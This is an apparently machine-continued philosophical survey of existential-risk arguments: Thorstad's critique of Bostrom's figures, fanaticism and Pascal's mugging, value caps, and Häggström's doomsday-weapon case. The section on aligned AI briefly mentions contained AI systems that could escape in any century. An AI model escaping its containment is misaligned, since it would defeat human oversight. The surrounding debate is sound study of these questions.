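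To adapt his model, suppose that value stays at v for k centuries, including this one, and then jumps to a billion times v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth about f × 10⁹ × v × (1 − r)ᵏ. With a risk of 20% and f at one tenth as before, the reduction is worth about 8 × 10¹⁷ lives if the jump comes after one century and about 10¹³ if it comes after 50. If it comes after 100, the jump adds only about 200 million lives, because humanity will almost certainly be extinct by then.

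A large, early jump in value is therefore enough to preserve the priority of safety, even if the danger never ends. This reply works only if such a jump is physically possible, comes within a few thousand years, and gives people resources that they use to create lives worth living. How quickly they do so matters too. Thorstad re-examined a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a project to reduce extinction risk beats a comparably expensive health programme as long as the continuing risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, the risk must be below about 0.15% a century.

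### The time of perils

Most defenders of existential safety reject the other assumption, that the danger will continue. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low and stay low if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase "time of perils", imagining civilizations that gain the power to destroy themselves and either learn to control it or perish.

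Let the perilous period last N centuries, with a risk r in each, and let the risk afterwards be q per century. The safe future is then worth S = v(1 − q)/q. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The part before the plus sign is at most f × v, the value in the original model. The part after it is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. Thorstad's figures for a risk of 20% and a reduction of one tenth appear below, converted into billions of lives by setting v to 10 billion.

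| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 83 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1 |

The slight reduction in existential risk is much more valuable than saving a billion people if the danger is brief and lasting safety follows. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the two are about equal again. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

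To reach Bostrom's Earth-only figure, the later risk must be lower than any in the table. At ten billion lives a century, a safe future holds about 10¹⁶ lives if the risk is one in a million per century. If the perils last two centuries, reducing the risk from 20% to 18% is then worth 1.6 × 10¹⁴ lives, close to the 2 × 10¹⁴ from the simple multiplication. So the hypothesis can support Bostrom's sums, but only if a risk of one in five falls by a factor of 200,000 within a couple of centuries and never rises much again.

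Thorstad examined several reasons for expecting such a drop and found them too weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. One form of wisdom might be unity, with nations acting for humanity instead of for themselves. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would make either of them care about less than seven times as many people. Thorstad thinks this would help, but not nearly enough.

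The economic argument from the previous section is that richer societies will pay for more safety. Thorstad called an early version by Leopold Aschenbrenner among the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objected that consumption drives risk in that version, whereas most pessimists worry about dangers from new technology. He also doubted that countries would spend what the model recommends, since each would prefer to let others pay. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's later work with Trammell includes dangers from developing technology, which answers part of the first objection, but it still relies on reasonably good policy.

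Settling space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could travel to Mars. Living around many stars would offer more protection because of the distances between them, but Thorstad expects this to take millennia, which is too long for the period of high risk to be short.

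Bostrom's own reasons are that, after technological maturity, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered and superintelligent advisers could foresee trouble. The researcher Carl Shulman is more specific in a list quoted in the EA Forum entry *Duration of the time of perils*. He predicts cheap detection and sterilization that would make civilization immune to biological threats, and local production that could recover quickly from disruption. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries. His argument is better than the appeal to wisdom because he names the defences, but it assumes that they will arrive in time and keep ahead of any new weapons.

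Guesses about how risk changes over time by default do not settle much. One commenter on Thorstad's forum post argued that humanity's long survival shows that risk was low in the past. If risk is high now, the commenter reasoned, it has jumped recently, and a return to low risk is not obviously stranger than risk staying high forever. Another replied that a steady upward trend or a slow oscillation would favour continued danger. The first commenter accepted that leaving out oscillation was a serious omission, but still did not think such reasoning could justify putting the probability of a time of perils as low as one in 100,000.

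### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Larks, commenting on *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper by Harris (2023), found this very unsatisfactory. As far as Larks could see, advanced AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. The complaint is strong because Thorstad's paper shows that the astronomical value of safety depends on the danger ending soon, but without considering the leading argument that the danger will end, it cannot show that the danger will continue.

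*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay in reply to Thorstad, makes this argument by treating superintelligence mainly as a transition risk. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it first appears, but if humanity survives, that danger may be over. An aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues good goals, might then neutralize the other risks too. The essay gives a subjective estimate of 5% or 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

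Another commenter on the summary, titotal, accepted that aligned AI could reduce other risks but thought it was wishful thinking to expect nearly zero risk forever. If AI permanently halved a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future would rise from four centuries to nine, which is excellent but not astronomical. The argument works only if AI removes almost all risk, including the risk from other AI systems.

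In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked what could cause a 10% risk every century forever. Once technology stopped advancing, a civilization could build defences against every known threat without worrying about new ones. A permanent risk that high would require a threat with no defence, or one so expensive to defend against that nobody would pay. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%. A software engineer disagreed, arguing that alignment might be impossible. People could then only contain AI systems, which could escape in any century.

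Aligned AI can therefore restore Bostrom's figures only if alignment is possible and the aligned system gains enough control to prevent every other catastrophe, then keeps it for millions of years without going wrong. Present efforts must also make this outcome more likely. The necessary control is itself a danger. Bostrom warned that monitoring the entire world population could create existential risks, such as permanent rule by a repressive regime.

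### Credence in an enormous future

Defenders do not need to show that any of these assumptions is probable. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Thorstad's constant 20% risk, on which survival this century is worth 50 billion lives, and gives the remaining 1% to a future in which survival is worth 10¹⁶ lives. The expected value of survival is then about 10¹⁴ lives, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Reducing risk by one thousandth of a percentage point would be worth about as much as saving a billion people.

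The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses the same reasoning with larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He gives Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives. He then allows a 10% chance that a state of nearly zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it without dying of something else first, which leaves 10⁴⁶. A reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰ would still be worth 10²⁶ lives. On this view, Thorstad's corrections lower the estimate by a few orders of magnitude but leave it very large.

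A reader of that post pointed out how much the case for safety changes over the course of the argument. The familiar case is that technology is dangerous and the future is large. The revised case adds that the same technology, used well, can eliminate all other risks, and that there is a small chance of a vast population afterwards. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept the revised case.

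Thorstad responded in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), that critics assign these probabilities without giving much evidence. A useful time of perils hypothesis combines four claims: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. He sees no reason to start with a 1% probability that all four are true. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for ages, and most deserve a tiny probability.

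Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default. It seemed extreme to Chappell to assign negligible probability to interstellar settlement within 2,000 years, or to a large improvement in safety from superintelligent AI. He agreed that such disagreements may be hard to resolve, but thought both sides should give arguments.

Much depends on whether the four claims share a cause. If each independently has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is one in 10,000. But a single development, such as permanent and reliable defences, could make the last three true together, and multiplying separate probabilities would then give far too low a figure. There is no comparable mechanism that would produce a dictator named Carol. This favours Chappell's position on the time of perils, but it does not justify the 1% figure.

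Thorstad's broader strategy is to keep removing zeros, since uncertainty about the time of perils, population and moral theory each reduces the total further. How far this succeeds depends on which of Bostrom's estimates one starts from. With 10¹⁶ lives, a reduction of two percentage points is worth about 200,000 times as much as saving a billion people, so removing five or six zeros reverses the choice. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth less than saving a billion people even with no zeros removed. With 10⁵² lives, the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth more than saving a billion people unless the chance that the estimate is right falls below 10⁻³⁵, and the argument then depends on whether probabilities that small deserve full weight.

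## Giving money to a stranger on a minute chance of protecting the future

Bostrom's largest estimates of the future give enormous weight to chances of protecting it as small as 10⁻²⁰. Someone who accepts that reasoning may have to act on it in situations far from philanthropy. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who persuades a man to buy a pint of beer by arguing that the purchase has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing human extinction. The stranger uses the man's own probabilities and published estimates of how many people could live in the future, without making threats or claiming magic powers.

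### The original mugging

Balfour adapted an earlier dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), in which a mugger who forgot to bring a gun has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. This fictional Pascal maximizes expected value, which he measures by adding up happy days of life. The mugger offers to return the next day with ten times the money, or 100 livres. Pascal thinks the chance of that is one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to pay him the larger sum.

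The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the mugger having these powers and using them to keep any promise. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days in return. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 days.

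Pascal's earlier refusal contains a decent reply, which is that bigger promises are less credible. If his confidence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Pascal gives up this reply when he accepts the same probability for every promise, however large.

### Ten expected lives for the price of a pint

Balfour's mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal who is completely impartial and puts no upper limit on value. The mugger gives him some reading, including Bostrom's 2013 paper. The descendant accepts the paper's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth.

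A secretive organisation, the mugger says, is about to release an airborne disease that will make Earth uninhabitable in as little as two years. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a billion. The brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines, and nobody else is close to having one for this disease. But it is £2 short on its electricity bill, and no other pub stocks its beer. If the story about the disease is true, Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the rest is true as well. The expected value of buying the mugger a pint is therefore

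10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity could survive the plague and still die out later. He puts the chance of that at 99%, which lowers the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. The mugger replies that this is still worth 200 days, since a life lasts about 20,000 days, and Pascal buys the pint. A tenth of a life is actually 2,000 days, and Pascal's correction is probably too large because it leaves out everyone who would live between the plague and the later extinction.

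Pascal can't reply that big promises deserve less belief, because the size of the reward comes from Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the future, not from the mugger. He could dispute that estimate by adopting Thorstad's assumption of a constant 20% risk per century, which makes surviving this century worth about 50 billion lives and the pint worth one day of life. He could also lower his probabilities, but to make the pint worth only an hour he would have to think the story about 50,000 times less likely than he does, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify that.

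### What maxipok requires in the pub

Pascal acts out of impersonal concern for humanity, so maxipok applies to him. By his own figures, buying the pint raises the probability of an OK outcome by about 10⁻¹⁷, which is one in a quadrillion multiplied by the 1% chance that nothing else destroys humanity later. If maxipok is taken literally, he should pay whether the mugger wants £2 or his house, unless he knows a better way to reduce existential risk. On the expected-value reading, he should pay up to the equivalent of a tenth of a life, which is still enough to cover the pint.

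A defender of maxipok will probably say that Pascal has better uses for £2. Whether he does depends on whose figures one accepts. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, estimates the return on biosecurity spending using deliberately cautious assumptions: a 1% risk of extinction this century, a tenth of it from biotechnology, and a $250 billion programme that removes one hundredth of that tenth. Each dollar then reduces the risk of extinction by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and £2 reduces it by about 10⁻¹⁶, a tenth of what Pascal expects from the pint. Tarsney also cites a more optimistic estimate, in which $100 billion removes a whole percentage point of risk. On that estimate, £2 does more than 200 times as much as the pint. A serious programme may well be the better choice, but the pint compares less badly with real proposals than one would hope.

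Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that almost everything he does could affect whether humanity survives. On the way to one shop, he would drive past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. Pascal replies that he can tell a similar story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. Since he can't work out which risk is greater, he proposes to treat them as equal and shop where he likes.

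The mugger answers that being able to tell both stories does not make them equally likely. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake and going to one shop would benefit Pascal by as much as a day of life, a difference in risk of more than 5 × 10⁻²¹ would outweigh that benefit. For someone who takes maxipok literally, any difference is enough. The mugger adds that Pascal might even have to commit murder. The Future of Humanity Institute's restriction to permissible methods would rule out murder, but it would not help Pascal choose a shop.

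### Where Bostrom stands

Bostrom's dialogue ends with Pascal handing over the wallet and states no moral. In the forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson reads it as an argument that fanaticism leads to absurdity. Bostrom's other work suggests that he regards fanaticism as a serious problem.

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considered a rule that gives strict priority to raising the chance of an infinitely good world. Under this rule, a minute increase in that chance would justify an act certain to destroy a million human species. Bostrom called this the fanaticism problem. He held that counterintuitive implications count against a theory, and do so decisively if they are bad enough.

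He thought the problem also arises with finite values. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighs everything else at stake if the catastrophe would affect enough people. Infinite values make the problem worse because any probability above zero then matters, whereas with finite values people can often object that the chance is too low for the size of the benefit.

Bostrom also rejected the reply that Balfour's Pascal gives about the shops, at least for infinite values. People estimate remote possibilities from analogies, hunches and the opinions of various authorities, and Bostrom thought it would be almost miraculous if these always cancelled out, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". If they don't, a person may have to make a huge sacrifice because of a hunch. Finite values make cancellation slightly easier, since a small enough remainder does no harm, but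 the shopping example suggests that the remainder has to be very small.

He left open how many strange cases a moral theory has to get right. Some people would reject a theory because of one absurd result in an impossible situation, while others ask only for sensible advice in fairly realistic ones. The more lenient standard suits a rule of thumb such as maxipok. By that standard, absurd results in cases involving wizards wouldn't count against maxipok, but Balfour's case is harder to dismiss because driving to the shops is realistic.

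When Bostrom set extremely small chances aside in his 2013 paper, he had already identified the problem that Balfour would later raise for maxipok, but he did not say how the rule should handle it.

### Accepting fanaticism

Formal results, including those in Beckstead and Thomas (2024), *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every way out of this problem is hard to accept. A theory must imply fanaticism, or that we should sometimes turn down a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

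Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* recommends accepting fanaticism. An example in the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* helps to explain why the alternatives are unattractive, although it also makes fanaticism look terrible. Someone who is certain of one more year of happy life is offered ten years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower. After 50,000 such trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Stopping after ten trades would have given them a 99% chance of ten billion years. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to say which trade to refuse, and each one looks just like the trade before it.

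Wilkinson argues that theories which avoid fanaticism have other faults. They either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or give very different verdicts when a probability changes slightly. They make the right choice depend on distant events that the person choosing can't affect. They may also require that person to make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more.

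If we accept fanaticism, the expected-value argument for maxipok still works when the reduction in risk is tiny. Pascal should buy the pint, and a donor should accept Bostrom's calculation with 10⁻²⁰. But a fanatic cares about the size of the prize, not existential safety in particular. Wilkinson's example is a choice between saving lives and funding speculative research into computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter, on the minute chance that they will one day support an enormous number of blissful lives. If that number is large enough, the research also beats a substantial reduction in existential risk.

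Fanaticism can even imply that we should cause an existential catastrophe. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines that Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, and heads means a vast number of happy planets. Over all 20 million offers, the chance that heads ever comes up is one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. Satan promises enough planets to make the expected value enormous, so Pascal accepts and almost certainly condemns humanity to a billion years of torture. A follower of maxipok would refuse, because accepting makes a catastrophe almost certain and a larger prize counts for nothing under the rule. Taken literally, though, maxipok is still fanatical about tiny changes in existential risk.

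### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people may treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. If the threshold is one in a trillion, Pascal can ignore the mugger's story and keep his £2. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, traces this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and reports that Monton defends it largely as a way to avoid fanaticism.

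How this affects maxipok depends on which probabilities fall below the threshold. Suppose people ignore the chance that their own action makes the difference. If a million donors each reduce existential risk by 10⁻¹³, together they reduce it by one in ten million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that saves a billion lives in expectation, yet each donor treats their own contribution as worthless. Kosonen discusses having people consider the chance that they make a difference together, but finds problems with that too. Small risks also add up over time. A society that ignores a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction on ten trillion separate occasions will almost certainly go extinct.

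Another version, called tail discounting, ignores the best and worst outcomes of an option up to a small total probability, such as 0.01% at each end. This avoids the difficulty with the donors because it depends on how likely the outcomes are, not on the chance that one person affects them. For the same reason, it does little to limit maxipok. Tarsney points out that if the risk of extinction is 50%, extinction is too likely to ignore, so someone who uses tail discounting will value a tiny reduction in that risk exactly as they would without it. Balfour's Pascal gives humanity a 1% chance of a very long future, which is also too likely to ignore. The pint raises that chance by 10⁻¹⁷, so it is still worth a tenth of a life.

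Tarsney thinks this kind of case is much more common than a choice between a sure thing and a single tiny chance. Existential catastrophe is neither certain nor impossible, whatever a donor does, and the donor changes its probability only slightly. (Whether work on AI risk changes the probability by only a tiny amount is disputed, as discussed in the case of donating to AI safety.) Tarsney describes a rule that ignores small differences in probability as well as small probabilities, but it leads to cycles in which a person prefers each option to the one before it and the first option to the last.

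Ignoring small probabilities raises other problems. Under some versions of the rule, which risks a person ignores depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. If they list every possible genetic variant separately, a one-in-1,000 risk of a terrible pandemic becomes ten billion risks of one in ten trillion, and they would ignore all of them. Tail discounting avoids this problem. Kosonen objects that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, which are sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave a person worse off. She examines several ways to escape the money pumps and concludes that one remains a difficult challenge.

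In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom argued that people sensibly ignore a possibility when its probability multiplied by its value is small. He called a threshold based only on probability "theoretically ugly" and warned that, if set too high, it would lead people to ignore nuclear accidents.

### Capping total value

If value has an upper limit, no mugger can promise enough to compensate for a very low probability. Suppose that N lives have a value of

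1 − exp(−N/10¹²).

For small populations, this is almost proportional to the number of lives. It levels off after a few trillion lives and never exceeds 1. A billion lives are worth about 0.001, and a future with 10¹⁶ lives is worth almost exactly 1. Reducing existential risk by d is therefore worth about d, so saving a billion lives outweighs any reduction smaller than about 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Without the cap, the threshold is 10⁻⁷, which is ten thousand times smaller.

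The cap also makes the exact size of the future unimportant. If the future holds 10⁵² lives instead of 10¹⁶, the threshold falls to 10⁻⁴³ without the cap but stays at 0.1 percentage points with it. The table assumes a future of 10⁵² lives and replaces 10¹² in the formula with higher figures. Its last column gives the most any promise can be worth to someone who thinks it has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being true.

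| Where value levels off | Cut in risk worth a billion lives | Most that the promise can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² lives | 10⁻³ | 0.0001 lives |
| 10²⁰ lives | 10⁻¹¹ | 10,000 lives |
| 10³⁰ lives | 10⁻²¹ | 100 trillion lives |
| No cap | 10⁻⁴³ | No limit |

With a cap of 10³⁰ lives, maxipok keeps a very high priority over present benefits, but almost any mugger can still exploit Pascal. Lowering the cap to 10¹² lives protects him but removes most of the case for maxipok based on astronomical numbers of future lives. The same cap applies to both, so a defender of maxipok can't choose a low cap for muggers and a high one for existential risk. Under the low cap, a very large cut in existential risk is still better than saving a billion people, but the small cuts in Bostrom's examples no longer are.

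This comparison values the billion lives on their own. The result changes if the cap applies to the total value of the world, as it does in the standard version of the view that Tarsney discusses. If humanity survives, the total is so close to the cap that saving a billion more people adds almost nothing, so saving them matters only if a catastrophe happens anyway. When the chance of catastrophe is c, saving them is worth about 0.001 × c, while reducing the risk by d is still worth about d.

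Removing one thousandth of the existing risk is then worth as much as saving a billion people, however small that risk is. If the risk is 10%, the threshold is one in 10,000. If the risk is one in a million, the threshold is one in a billion, a hundred times lower than it would be without a cap. Tarsney argues more generally that people who cap value this way and expect a very good future will prefer even a tiny reduction in an already small risk of extinction to a definite benefit such as saving a life. The cap can therefore make them care more about slight improvements in safety, even though it stops them from pursuing tiny chances of a paradise.

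Maxipok taken literally is an extreme example. It behaves as if every OK outcome were worth 1 and every catastrophe 0, so it already has a cap. That is why its followers can resist Kosonen's Satan but not Balfour's mugger. (By making large futures almost equal in value, a cap can also support the claim that differences between OK outcomes hardly matter, which comes up in the case of the world government.)

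A cap on total value has strange results of its own. If nine trillion happy beings live in distant galaxies, the formula makes saving a billion people on Earth worth about one eight-thousandth as much as it would be without them. Wilkinson objects to this kind of dependence on distant events. Kosonen argues that if the goodness of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, a cap can also lead people to choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

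### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney uses distant events differently, to argue that even people who reject fanaticism should often act as if they were maximizing expected value. His argument needs only a weak principle called stochastic dominance, under which one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one level.

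The total value of the world includes things nobody can change now, such as the lives of past people and animals and perhaps of distant aliens. Nobody knows how much this is worth. Estimates of the number of wild animals alive today vary by factors of hundreds or more, and it isn't clear whether their lives have been good or bad on average.

Suppose this uncertainty covers a range of about a trillion human lives. Saving one life brings the world up to a particular level of value only if everything else has left it one life short, and the chance of that is about one in a trillion. A long shot with a better than one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a vast future is more likely to bring the world up to that level. The long shot stochastically dominates saving the one life if this is true of every level, which requires that extremely high and low totals for the rest of the world are not too improbable.

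The threshold is roughly the sure benefit divided by the spread of the uncertainty. Public health charities can save a life for about $3,500, so Tarsney asks how much the same money could reduce existential risk. His estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, but he thinks it very likely that a careful analysis would favour reducing existential risk. If he is right, maxipok's advice to philanthropists still holds even if they reject fanaticism, cap value or use tail discounting.

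His argument gives Balfour's Pascal less reason to buy the pint. If £2 could otherwise save about a thousandth of a life and the uncertainty covers a trillion lives, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵. The pint has only a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of securing the long future, so stochastic dominance doesn't require him to buy it. Tarsney similarly concludes that someone with a very small chance of carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity doesn't have to avoid restaurants for the rest of their life. But this result depends on the estimate of the uncertainty. If it covers 100 trillion lives, the threshold falls to 10⁻¹⁷, and Pascal may again have to pay.

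It seems odd that a decision about a pint should depend on how many fish have ever lived and whether they enjoyed their lives. Wilkinson would count this dependence as a drawback, but Tarsney's argument requires it. The argument also assumes that value adds up impartially across all beings, so it has much less force for someone who gives special weight to people alive now.

### Leaving some choices open

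When stochastic dominance doesn't settle a choice, Tarsney thinks rationality often leaves it open. A person may cap their values or have incomplete preferences, meaning they don't rank some pairs of options. This differs from finding the options equally good. If Pascal were indifferent between buying the pint and keeping his £2, adding a free bag of crisps would persuade him to buy the pint. If his preferences are incomplete, the crisps may make no difference.

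Incomplete preferences can expose people to money pumps, because someone with no ranking between options might accept one trade after another and end up with less than they started with. In 2023, Tarsney proposed that people treat their choices as commitments. Someone who gives up a long shot for a sure benefit then ranks the benefit at least as high as the long shot from that point on, and accepts whatever follows from this ranking. They can turn down long shots for a long time, but their earlier choices may eventually force them to accept one. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney replaces this with the requirement that people not intend a series of choices if another available series stochastically dominates it.

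On this view, Pascal may rationally follow maxipok in the pub or ignore it. An impartial person is allowed to prioritise minute reductions in existential risk, although stochastic dominance may still require them to do so in large philanthropic decisions. Tarsney acknowledges that this view may permit too much. It gives up the common judgement that it is irrational to trade a certain and very good future for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better one. It also offers little guidance to someone who has already accepted the mugger's figures and wants to know whether to pay.

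## Attacking a country that may hide a doomsday weapon

Balfour's mugger warned that taking tiny risks of extinction seriously might one day require murder. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already described a similar case on a far larger scale in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and intends to wipe out humanity. The evidence is credible, and the lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, but nobody knows the person's identity or exact location. Häggström wrote that a president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

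### The president's sum

Germany has about 84 million people. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, then removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives.

That is ten billion, about 120 times Germany's population. A president who took maxipok literally wouldn't need to make this calculation, because under the rule the deaths matter only if they change the probability of an OK outcome.

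The table shows how likely the lunatic must be to succeed for the attack to save more lives than it takes, assuming for now that the attack is certain to stop the lunatic and has no other effects.

| Who counts | Lives lost if humanity dies out | Chance of success at which the attack breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.3 × 10⁹ | 1 in 100 |
| Future people too, if risk stays at 20% a century | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 600 |
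| Future people too, Earth-only estimate | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 120 million |
| Future people too, accessible universe | 10³² | 1 in 10²⁴ |

If the probability is one in a million, the attack passes only in the last two rows. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) made two similar calculations for an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He got 8,000 expected deaths when he counted people alive now, and ten billion when he used Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

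In the first row, someone who cares only about people alive today, and simply adds up lives, should also destroy Germany if the lunatic's chance of success is above 1%. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accordingly called the case a classic objection to all forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. He is right that Bostrom's argument did not create the problem. But on the Earth-only estimate, the attack becomes justified at a probability about a million times lower, and weak evidence of a one-in-a-million danger is much easier to find than good evidence of a 1% danger.

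### What Häggström meant by the example

Häggström found it hard to find a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, and was inclined to accept it as long as the discussion stayed abstract. But he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy. It reminded him of the saying about breaking eggs to make an omelette, which people have used to suggest that "a bit of genocide or so might be a good thing" if it helps to bring about utopia. He concluded that there are things people cannot do "no matter how much future value is at stake".

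The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, made the passage well known. Torres (2021), in *Is existential risk a useless category?*, quoted it at length and pointed out that not everyone would accept Häggström's absolute prohibition. Bostrom had written in 2002 that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters in history were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and Torres suggested that someone might describe the annihilation of Germany the same way. In a magazine article quoted in the forum discussion *Phil Torres' article*, Torres went further and accused longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, of giving themselves a "moral excuse" to minimize future atrocities.

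Häggström objected to this use of his work. In a comment on that discussion, he said Torres had repeatedly cited him in a way that misleadingly suggested he opposed longtermism, and that he had complained to Torres about this in 2020. *Emile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment*, a hostile pseudonymous article that Torres has called defamatory, reports that some of Torres's later pieces left out the words in which Häggström said he was inclined to accept Bostrom's conclusion. Without those words, Häggström's warning about how leaders might use the argument looks like a rejection of it. Torres's worry doesn't depend on what Häggström believes or intended, though. If the argument is valid and a leader accepts its premises, the leader has a reason to attack.

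Häggström has since become more sceptical of the calculation. In 2025 he wrote that multiplying a very small probability by a very large consequence puts us "on shaky grounds", and that he would not declare a risk morally prohibited on that basis alone. He still thought longtermism had much in its favour, but had come to see the appeal to future lives as "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, which in his view threatens people alive today. *Full speed ahead!* repeats his old warning about policymakers and applies it to a newer paper by Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence (discussed in a later case).

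### What advocates of force have proposed

Several people who worry about existential risk have defended using force against states, though nobody has proposed bombing a country because of a one-in-a-million risk. These proposals differ a good deal from the president's plan and from one another.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that countries should keep "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". His example was advanced nanotechnology that could assemble almost anything atom by atom. He supposed that people could use it to build destructive replicators long before anyone could build a defence, and that the designs were already on the internet. In that case, rogue states, hate groups or lone psychopaths would eventually destroy the biosphere. He hoped most countries would agree to regulate the technology until defences were ready. Any that refused would first face pressure to join,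 and if all persuasion failed, the coalition would threaten or use force.

Bostrom supported intervention only if failing to act would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability". The intervention should be just strong enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. It might also be right to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. Under those conditions, he thought the need to save humanity overrode national sovereignty, and he regarded a government's decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as itself an act of aggression.

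Häggström's president meets almost none of these conditions. The probability is tiny, the German government has done nothing wrong and would presumably help to find the lunatic, and killing 84 million people to stop one person is far more than the minimum force. Still, Bostrom didn't say how high a "high probability" is. His conditions also don't follow from maxipok, which favours force at any probability as long as it makes an OK outcome more likely. They resemble the traditional requirements for a just war but lack the absolute protection for civilians, so they would not clearly rule out killing a great many innocent people if no lesser force would work.

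Surveillance could find the lunatic without bombing anyone. In 2013 Bostrom compared technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make, does enormous harm and cannot be effectively defended against. He developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. If even one person in a million would use such a bomb, about 8,000 people would, and some would succeed unless the authorities could stop nearly all of them.

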